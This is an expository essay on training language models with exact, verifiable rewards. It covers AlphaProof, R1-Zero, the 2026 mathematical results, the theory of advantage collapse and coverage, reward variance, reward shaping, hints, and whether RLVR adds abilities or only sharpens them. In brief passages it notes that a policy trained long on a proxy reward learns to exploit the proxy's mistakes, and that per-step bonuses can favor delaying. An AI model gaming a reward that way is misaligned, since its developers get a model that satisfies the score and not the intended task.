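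The competition questions were not among the training questions, so the gain carried over to new problems of a similar kind. But R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages within a single answer. Its reward covered only the final answer and the required format, so it did not favor readable prose. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the later R1.

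*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, which used Lean itself as the source of reward. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the statements, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, since any well-formed statement is a valid exercise for a prover, even if it doesn't match the original problem.

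For especially hard problems, the team added a second round of training. The system generated many variants of the target problem, some of them easier, and trained on those before returning to the original. This helps with premise 2 by creating tasks on which some attempts succeed. It also relies less on premise 4, because the practice problems closely resemble the target problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days per problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

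AlphaProof fits the argument best of these cases. Its reward was exact for proving a given statement, its developers have described the training, and the resulting system was strong but not perfect.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Two years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine described the result as resolving a Millennium Prize problem. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, running on an internal model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

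On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to its model. The model fully solved 63% of them, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed, which is extraordinary for open questions but far from perfect.

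The next release, on October 26, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables so that a list of conditions, each on at most three variables, all hold. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms were known, but according to the hypothesis every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n steps in the worst case. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, as Aaronson (2026) summarized it. The factor 1/√log n eventually falls below any fixed fraction, but very slowly, from about 0.38 for a thousand variables to 0.22 for a billion. The refutation, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called the week's big news, came with a machine-checked Lean proof.

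Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, followed on November 20. It is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more than people have ever written in the language.

These results are excellent evidence that current models are strong at mathematics, but weaker evidence that exact rewards made them so, because a Lean check on a finished proof does not show what reward trained the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalizing and verifying the proof took a further 17 hours and used GPT-6 Astra. A different model had found the proof. In the October 6 release, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so the model can evidently produce mathematics in forms that a proof checker cannot grade.

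The laboratories mostly disclose how they ran the models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October 6 results to an "internal frontier model". Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and short summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. Anthropic gives more detail about a new lower bound that an unreleased version of Claude found while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. A staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. The project used 31 million output tokens.

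Even complete records of this kind would leave the training reward unknown. It could have come from a proof checker, as for AlphaProof, an answer key, as for R1-Zero, or a fallible judge. DeepSeek used such a judge in 2025 when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, with grades from another language model as the reward. If OpenAI did something similar, the autumn results would show how well training can work with an inexact reward, and would give little support to the argument for exact ones.

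The records also make it harder to credit training alone. A system that makes hundreds of attempts and checks them as it goes can succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, as Codex did with a hundred attempts per problem. Training must have made successful attempts likely enough to find, but the system found them by searching and checking.

How far this skill extends beyond mathematics is a separate question that bears on premise 4. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not generalize far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Wei had expected this unevenness as a consequence of the law, with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. Such a pattern is a reason to doubt that exact rewards on checkable tasks will produce a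 model that is strong at everything.

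## When an exact reward gives too little to learn from

An exact reward satisfies premise 1 of the argument, but a policy may still learn very little from it. Premises 2 and 3 require that some attempts succeed and that updates turn those successes into a better policy in a feasible time.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, so the update contains no information about how to solve the problem, even though the verifier judged each attempt correctly. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, notes that the KL penalty still acts on such a group but only pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

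A policy that solves a problem with probability p fails all G attempts in a group with probability (1 − p)^G, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes. At p = 1% and G = 8, every attempt fails in 92% of groups, so those groups have zero advantages. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also have zero advantages, but the policy has little left to learn from those problems.

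*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28–45% of groups had identical rewards in experiments on mathematics problems, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training runs, the share of such groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, so part of this correlation must come from weak models failing more often on hard problems and also finishing with lower accuracy.

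The remedy from He et al. is to add made-up rewards to the group before computing the advantages. If eight real attempts score 0 and one made-up reward is 0.1, each real attempt gets an advantage of about −0.35. The update then makes all eight less likely, which may push the policy to try something else, but it can't favor the attempt that came closest. He et al. report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

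### A lock with twenty choices

If a lock opens only when twenty yes-or-no choices are all right, a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise is exact. A policy that chooses at random opens the lock once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average, so 5.3 million attempts, the number in R1-Zero's training run, would contain about five successes. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each choice opens it 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time, and a group of eight of its attempts contains at least one success about 65% of the time. Both cases use the same verifier and training algorithm and differ only in the starting policy.

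Progress is fast once successes appear. Suppose the random policy opens the lock, and the update raises the probability of each right choice from 50% to 55%. The chance of opening the lock rises by a factor of 1.1²⁰, about 6.7, to one in 156,000. Most of the attempts are therefore spent waiting for the first few successes, and longer tasks make the wait much longer. With 100 choices, a policy that makes 90% of its choices correctly succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and even one that makes 99% correctly succeeds in only 37% of attempts.

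In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a similar result for simplified language models in which only the last layer learns. If the starting model produces the right response with probability α, training can make that response nearly certain with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α. If that model is no better than random choice, α shrinks exponentially with response length, so the number of checks can grow exponentially.

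### What the starting model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether clever exploration could make up for a weak starting model. They measure the starting model's coverage by

C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and outputs y

where π\* is the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. C is roughly the number of outputs one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance, so a low C means good coverage. If the penalty is small, C for the lock is about 8 with the 90% policy and about a million with the random one.

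The answer depends on whether we count the outputs that the verifier has to score or the outputs that the model has to generate. Exploration that seeks out informative outputs can keep the number scored small even if coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number generated is at least on the order of C, or of quantities that grow exponentially with 1/β and with the number of features in the model, if those are smaller. An algorithm can avoid this bound only by having the verifier score a fixed fraction of all possible outputs.

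In the proof, a single good output is hidden among many. A learner can either sample from the starting model about C times until the good output appears or search blindly through settings of the model's parameters. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many outputs but sends the verifier only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already scored. This saves a lot of time if the verifier is a slow proof checker or a person, but the model still has to generate the outputs.

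These are worst-case results for models with one trainable layer. Real problems usually resemble other problems, and a policy may learn from those. Still, the theory supports the same conclusion as the lock example, that an exact verifier identifies a success when one occurs, but the starting model determines how long it takes for one to occur.

Good coverage can also disappear during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem where the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. But REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, can need exponentially many steps to come close to the best policy. The average reward rises throughout, but early in training the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. The analysis uses exact gradients, the directions of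 change training would compute if it could average over every possible output, so unlucky sampling is not the cause.

A small example shows how this can start. Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to the best output (reward 1), 70% to a good one (reward 0.9) and 20% to a bad one (reward 0). The average reward is 0.73. REINFORCE pushes each output up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and this average. The push is 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 for the best output and 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119 for the good one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the good output's probability rises to 74%, the best output's falls to 9.7%, and the average reward rises to 0.76.

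This cannot happen with a pass/fail reward on a single problem, because the average reward is then the probability of a right answer. Where it does happen, a KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues show that regularly replacing the reference model with the latest policy helps, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to its own starting point. DeepSeek had done this when it trained R1-Zero.

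### Accurate rewards with low variance

Rare success is one case of a more general problem, which is that a reward may hardly distinguish between the outputs a policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. Its accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground-truth reward, their term for the intended reward. Its reward variance, for a given policy π and prompt x, is

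Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − average reward )² ]

with outputs y drawn from π. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are and on which outputs the policy tends to produce.

Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. If the better one gets a reward of 1 and the worse one gets 0, the variance of the reward is 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 rank the outputs in the same order, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller.

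Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 10,000, this minimum time grows about 21-fold. The bound applies to progress on both the ground-truth reward and the reward used in training. It holds because low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

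Their next theorem concerns policies that have a separate adjustable score for every output. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training can take arbitrarily long, and an almost entirely inaccurate one with which it is fast. The slow reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The fast one gives a high score to one good output, which is the only one training has to find, and may rank nearly everything else wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%.

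"Accurate" here means only that the reward ranks pairs correctly. The slow reward model in this theorem can give scores far from the intended ones, so it is not exact in the sense of r̃ = r\*, and the theorem doesn't show that an exact reward can be worse than a bad one. But the bound on training time also applies to exact rewards. In the lock, the exact reward has a variance of 0.107 under the 90% policy and about one millionth under the random policy.

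The experiments tested an exact reward more directly. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general requests. A separate reward model stood in for human preferences and served as the ground truth. They compared it with five proxies fitted to its rankings, and with a version of the ground truth that kept the order of all outputs but squeezed the scores together. All the rewards were on a common scale. These are the values for four of them at the start of training:

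| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted only to the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy fitted only to other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on less accurate proxies raised the true reward much faster than training on the squeezed ground truth. This advantage applies to a short, fixed training budget. If training on a proxy continues for long enough, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall, because the policy learns to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

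After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The exact values mean little because they come from a handful of rewards, one of them designed to be accurate but slow to learn from. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance also depends on the policy. In an experiment with four public reward models, which one led to the greatest improvement depended on the starting model. One had the highest variance for every starting model, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can therefore mislead a developer who wants to train on one. This objection doesn't apply to picking the best of several finished outputs, where a perfectly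 accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order matters.

### Rescaling the reward

A designer could rescale the rewards, since multiplying them by 100 multiplies their variance by 10,000. GRPO rescales within each group by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 lead to the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as an adaptive step size. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, in an idealized version with pass/fail rewards, GRPO still maximizes a quantity that rises with the probability of a right answer.

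This is a good reply when an exact reward gives scores that are merely close together. It fails when all attempts get the same score, because eight zeros multiplied by any factor are still eight zeros. Rescaling also doesn't make successes more common, so a random policy will still open the lock once in a million attempts.

Rescaling also magnifies any error in the scores. If a reward model gives two equally good essays 0.50 and 0.51 by chance, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable, hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered, and makes little difference with exact pass/fail rewards in mathematics. An exact reward thus benefits from rescaling without magnifying scoring errors.

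### Which step earned the reward

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, while a single attempt by R1-Zero could run to 32,768 tokens. Credit assignment is the problem of finding which of those tokens contributed to the result. Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the lock, a failed attempt by the 90% policy contains on average 17.7 right choices and 2.3 wrong ones, and the update makes all twenty less likely.

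Learning still works on average. An attempt that gets a given choice wrong always fails, while an attempt that gets it right succeeds 13.5% of the time (0.9¹⁹), so over many groups the right choices earn more reward on average. But success depends mostly on the other nineteen choices, so the trainer needs many attempts to separate the effect of one choice from luck. With 100 choices instead of 20, the 13.5% falls to 0.003%.

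The problem is worse for agents, which are models that take many actions, such as searching the web or running programs, before they finish. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives an example in which a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

One alternative is to compare individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this assigns credit more precisely but gives noisier estimates. Its method combines credit for each step with credit for the whole attempt. On simulated household and shopping tasks, it had the highest average success rate among the methods compared. The method makes better use of the existing reward, but it still needs some attempts to end differently from others.

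### Shaping the reward

A designer can also add rewards along the way, at some risk. In university slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) quotes an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent got a reward for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that estimates how promising each state is. For each move from state s to state s′, training adds

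F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse is true too. With γ = 1, the additions along any path sum to the last potential minus the first, so driving in a circle earns nothing. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environments.

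For the lock, let Φ be 1 as long as every choice so far is right, and 0 after the first mistake. A right choice then earns 1 − 1 = 0 and the first wrong one earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the penalty comes at the mistake itself. The last right choice earns 1 for opening the lock, minus 1 because Φ drops to 0 at the end. This Φ equals the best possible total reward from each state, which Klassen notes would make learning easy, but computing it requires already knowing the combination.

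Rougher estimates can help too. Ng, Harada and Russell used estimates based on distance to the goal in a grid world and on the number of subgoals already reached, and learning became substantially faster. On a simulated humanoid robot, however, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginally faster learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with better estimates of each action's value. Shaping is therefore another way to supply a good starting point, and someone has to have the knowledge that goes into Φ.

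Shaping can also have no effect when training language models. If γ is 1, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every attempt at a prompt. Basic GRPO compares only the totals, so the shaping rewards cancel out. They help only if the training algorithm credits steps separately. Adding arbitrary bonuses instead avoids the cancellation but loses the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favor policies that delay finishing.

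### Partial credit, easier tasks and hints

With a check after every choice, a learner that can retry each one would need at most 40 guesses to open the lock. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with step-by-step checks, the number of reward checks no longer has to grow exponentially with the length of the response. In their experiment, responses that the starting model almost never produced became more likely when each step earned a reward, but their probability stayed near zero when only the outcome did. It is hard to find a check that recognizes progress. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

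A final result can also earn a graded score. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes a reward that grades failures by severity, so a group of eight wrong answers can still have unequal rewards. Reducing a graded score to pass/fail discards information. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on drawing boxes around objects in photographs. Judged by a lenient standard, a policy trained to pass a fixed overlap threshold did about as well as one trained on the full score, but it did worse by standards stricter than its threshold. More attempts per image did not close the gap, because a box that barely passed earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

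Some trainers discard uniform groups and draw new problems, as in the method DAPO, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. Each update then contains useful comparisons, but the policy learns nothing from the problems it always fails. A curriculum instead starts with problems that the policy can sometimes solve and adds harder ones as it improves. AlphaProof did something similar when it trained on variants of a hard target problem. This works only if the easier problems teach skills that the harder ones need. For example, learning to open a lock with three choices doesn't help the policy open an unrelated lock with twenty.

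Revealing part of a solution creates an easier version of the same problem. If a hint gives the first 17 choices of the lock, a random policy gets the rest right one time in eight. Once it learns those last three, the hint can shrink to 16 choices, then 15. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) applies this idea to a set of hard mathematics problems, of which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 attempts each. Its method reveals just enough of a reference solution to bring the success rate near a chosen target. This requires having a reference solution, and the policy must eventually solve the problems without the hint.

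Even a much less specific hint can help. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added only the name of a possible technique to each attempt, such as "Generating functions". A small language model suggested the techniques without solving the problems, and nobody checked its suggestions. The policy was also trained to repeat its successful answers without the hint. With eight attempts per problem, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 48.9%. Ordinary GRPO needed 32 attempts per problem to reach 48.7%, and with 64 it reached only 45.1%, so drawing more attempts did not reliably replace the hints.

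Lee and colleagues fixed the list of techniques before training, and they acknowledge that it may become less useful as the policy changes. The list also has to contain a technique that makes success more likely. An unsolved problem has no reference solution to reveal, and nobody knows in advance which technique or easier problem will help.

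## Whether exact rewards add abilities or sharpen existing ones

Once a policy has some successes to learn from, RLVR makes success more frequent. Some researchers hold that the trained model can solve problems the starting model could not, while others hold that training only sharpens the model, making it more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. The dispute bears on premise 3, which says that updates turn successes into a better policy.

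*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. "Could not solve" therefore has to mean that the model found no solution within a practical number of attempts. Failing 256 times in a row shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%, so a problem that looks unsolvable in one experiment may be solvable in another with more attempts.

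### The starting model catches up

The dispute took its present form in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest starting model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

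Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH, and tested it at several points:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
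| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, pass@1 on new problems had nearly tripled, but with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than before. Most of this loss came late. After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than one percentage point, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark, it had risen slightly.

The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the starting models. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's worked solutions, clearly beat its starting model across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current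 RLVR stays within the limits of the starting model. They argue that a model sampling from its pretrained habits rarely tries anything unfamiliar, and that when it does, the result is usually nonsense and fails. Some models even improve when the rewards are noisy or spurious, which Wu and colleagues mention as a further reason to suspect that training mostly exploits abilities the model already has.

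The obvious remedies did not remove the effect. Making 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Sampling more randomly from the trained model still left it behind the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an objective without a KL penalty makes no reference to the starting model and so allows forgetting. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

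Two studies of the models' internals also support the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes the distribution of final outputs without reshaping the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that the model's representation as a whole stays largely the same during training, and that this stability helps the model improve on easy problems but limits what it learns from hard ones.

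### Longer training

NVIDIA replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). As *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarizes it, the claim is that long training across diverse domains does expand what a model can solve. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used a modified GRPO. To keep the policy from settling too early on a few kinds of output, it set separate clipping limits for raising and lowering probabilities, discarded groups with identical rewards, kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

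Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, tested two ProRL models problem by problem, with budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 attempts. For the second model and its starting model, the 3,404 questions divided as follows:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

The 48 gains count against the strictest version of the sharpening view, and 39 of them were outside mathematics. On a few kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead even with the largest number of attempts. More often the gain was in reliability. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting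 model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

All eight trained models in the comparison lost more problems than they gained, though the two with 14 billion parameters each lost only 23 of 2,950, against gains of 8 and 16. Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of one starting model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning left coverage the same or better on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The narrowing therefore comes at least partly from the training method.

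### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses inflate the starting model's score at large k. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written chain of thought (CoT) are correct.

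They applied CoT-Pass@k to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times, and they inspected doubtful cases by hand. Under ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which the starting model could not have memorized because they appeared after its training data ended.

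The lead did not extend to every benchmark. On two easier ones, the starting model could solve the problems correctly with enough attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The measure also depends on a judge that can make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, on AIME problems that their 7-billion-parameter models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. Some of the starting model's successes after many attempts were therefore lucky guesses, but few were in this small sample.

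Programs are much harder to guess, because they have to pass tests. Wen and colleagues found that RLVR improved pass@k for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models, so results on programming evidently depend on the model and the training recipe.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

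Training can make new problems solvable and still reduce the total number a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. The starting model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of 976 problems from other benchmarks. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve.

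Many of the gains could be luck. If a problem's true success rate has not changed, a single success is equally likely to fall in the first 256 attempts or the second. Five successes would all fall in the second set by chance only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 70 early gains had five or more successes, and with hundreds of problems, even those could be chance. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more successes before training.

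Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises this by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times that increase. For k = 256, the factor is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. Once a problem has produced one success in a group of eight, further updates on it can hardly improve pass@256. They can still concentrate probability on the solutions the policy already favors, at the expense of others. The name for this narrowing is diversity collapse. By the end of training, 64% of the training problems had seven or eight successes in eight attempts, up from 16%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

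An intervention gives stronger evidence than the counts. When the researchers updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal when all eight attempts fail, but this training gave each failure a reward of −1, which pushed the policy away from the wrong answers it had tried. The model could solve many of these problems, but only rarely. Even a problem with a 99% chance of being solved in 256 attempts will go unsolved in eight attempts 87% of the time. A milder version, which concentrates updates on problems with few successes, matched or slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the starting model, a difference of three problems.

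*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar turnover for GRPO in other experiments, with 6.3% of the originally solvable problems forgotten and 5.4% newly solved. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that learning hard problems can expand what the model solves, but makes it forget easy ones.

### Small gains that multiply

Sharpening existing abilities can produce a new one. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and 128 attempts have only about a 27% chance of including a success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this obstacle the multiplicative barrier. If practice on the separate steps raises the success rate on each to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and a handful of attempts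 is usually enough.

The experiments testing this idea used four invented algebraic systems, so that the models could not have seen the problems before. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained with GRPO on single operations only, then tested on problems that chained two to five of them. After training, the models could solve some chains they had not solved before. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, some individual skills got worse, because training maximizes the average reward, which can rise even when one skill declines.

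Both sides can accept this result, because the model learned no new kind of step but became able to solve problems that had been out of practical reach. With 1,024 attempts instead of 128, though, the untrained model in the example would have solved the five-step problem about 92% of the time, so the same improvement would have counted as sharpening. The mechanism also needs every step to succeed sometimes, since improving four of the steps doesn't help if the other one never succeeds.

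### Which problems training loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls it pass@k inversion when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k falls. Zhou sorts problems by the starting model's success rate and argues that the losses occur on "boundary" problems, which the model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. Many groups of attempts at such a problem contain no success and so produce no update. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared weights, and the rare correct solution may disappear before training reinforces it.

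Zhou's measurements call for caution because the paper reports 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems in all. Its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the starting model and the first GRPO run are also identical to those of Yue and colleagues, although it presents them as its own. Yuan and colleagues provide better support. Before training, their model solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 attempts, although such problems are also the most likely to be lost by chance.

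The two papers recommend nearly opposite remedies. Zhou keeps the policy close to the starting model on problems where all eight attempts fail, while Yuan and colleagues concentrate training on those problems. Both report better pass@256 than ordinary GRPO, so it is still unclear which updates are harmful.

A lost solution may also be dormant. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another is 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure the share that a 3-billion-parameter model found in 320 attempts per puzzle. The share rose from 10% to 34% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to 11% by step 275.

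The researchers then supplied just the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", for openings the trained model rarely used. The share of attempts that completed a solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the model at step 50 had completed only 11.3%. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

### How pass@k misleads

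Suppose a test has three problems. Training raises the success rate on the first from 2% to 90%, lowers it on the second from 2% to zero, and raises it on the third from 0.01% to 5%. Pass@256 falls only from 67.1% to 66.7%, although the third problem has gone from practically unsolvable to easy with repeated attempts. A flat or falling pass@k curve therefore cannot show that training added nothing. Lucky guesses also tend to hide gains, because the starting model gets credit for solutions it never worked out.

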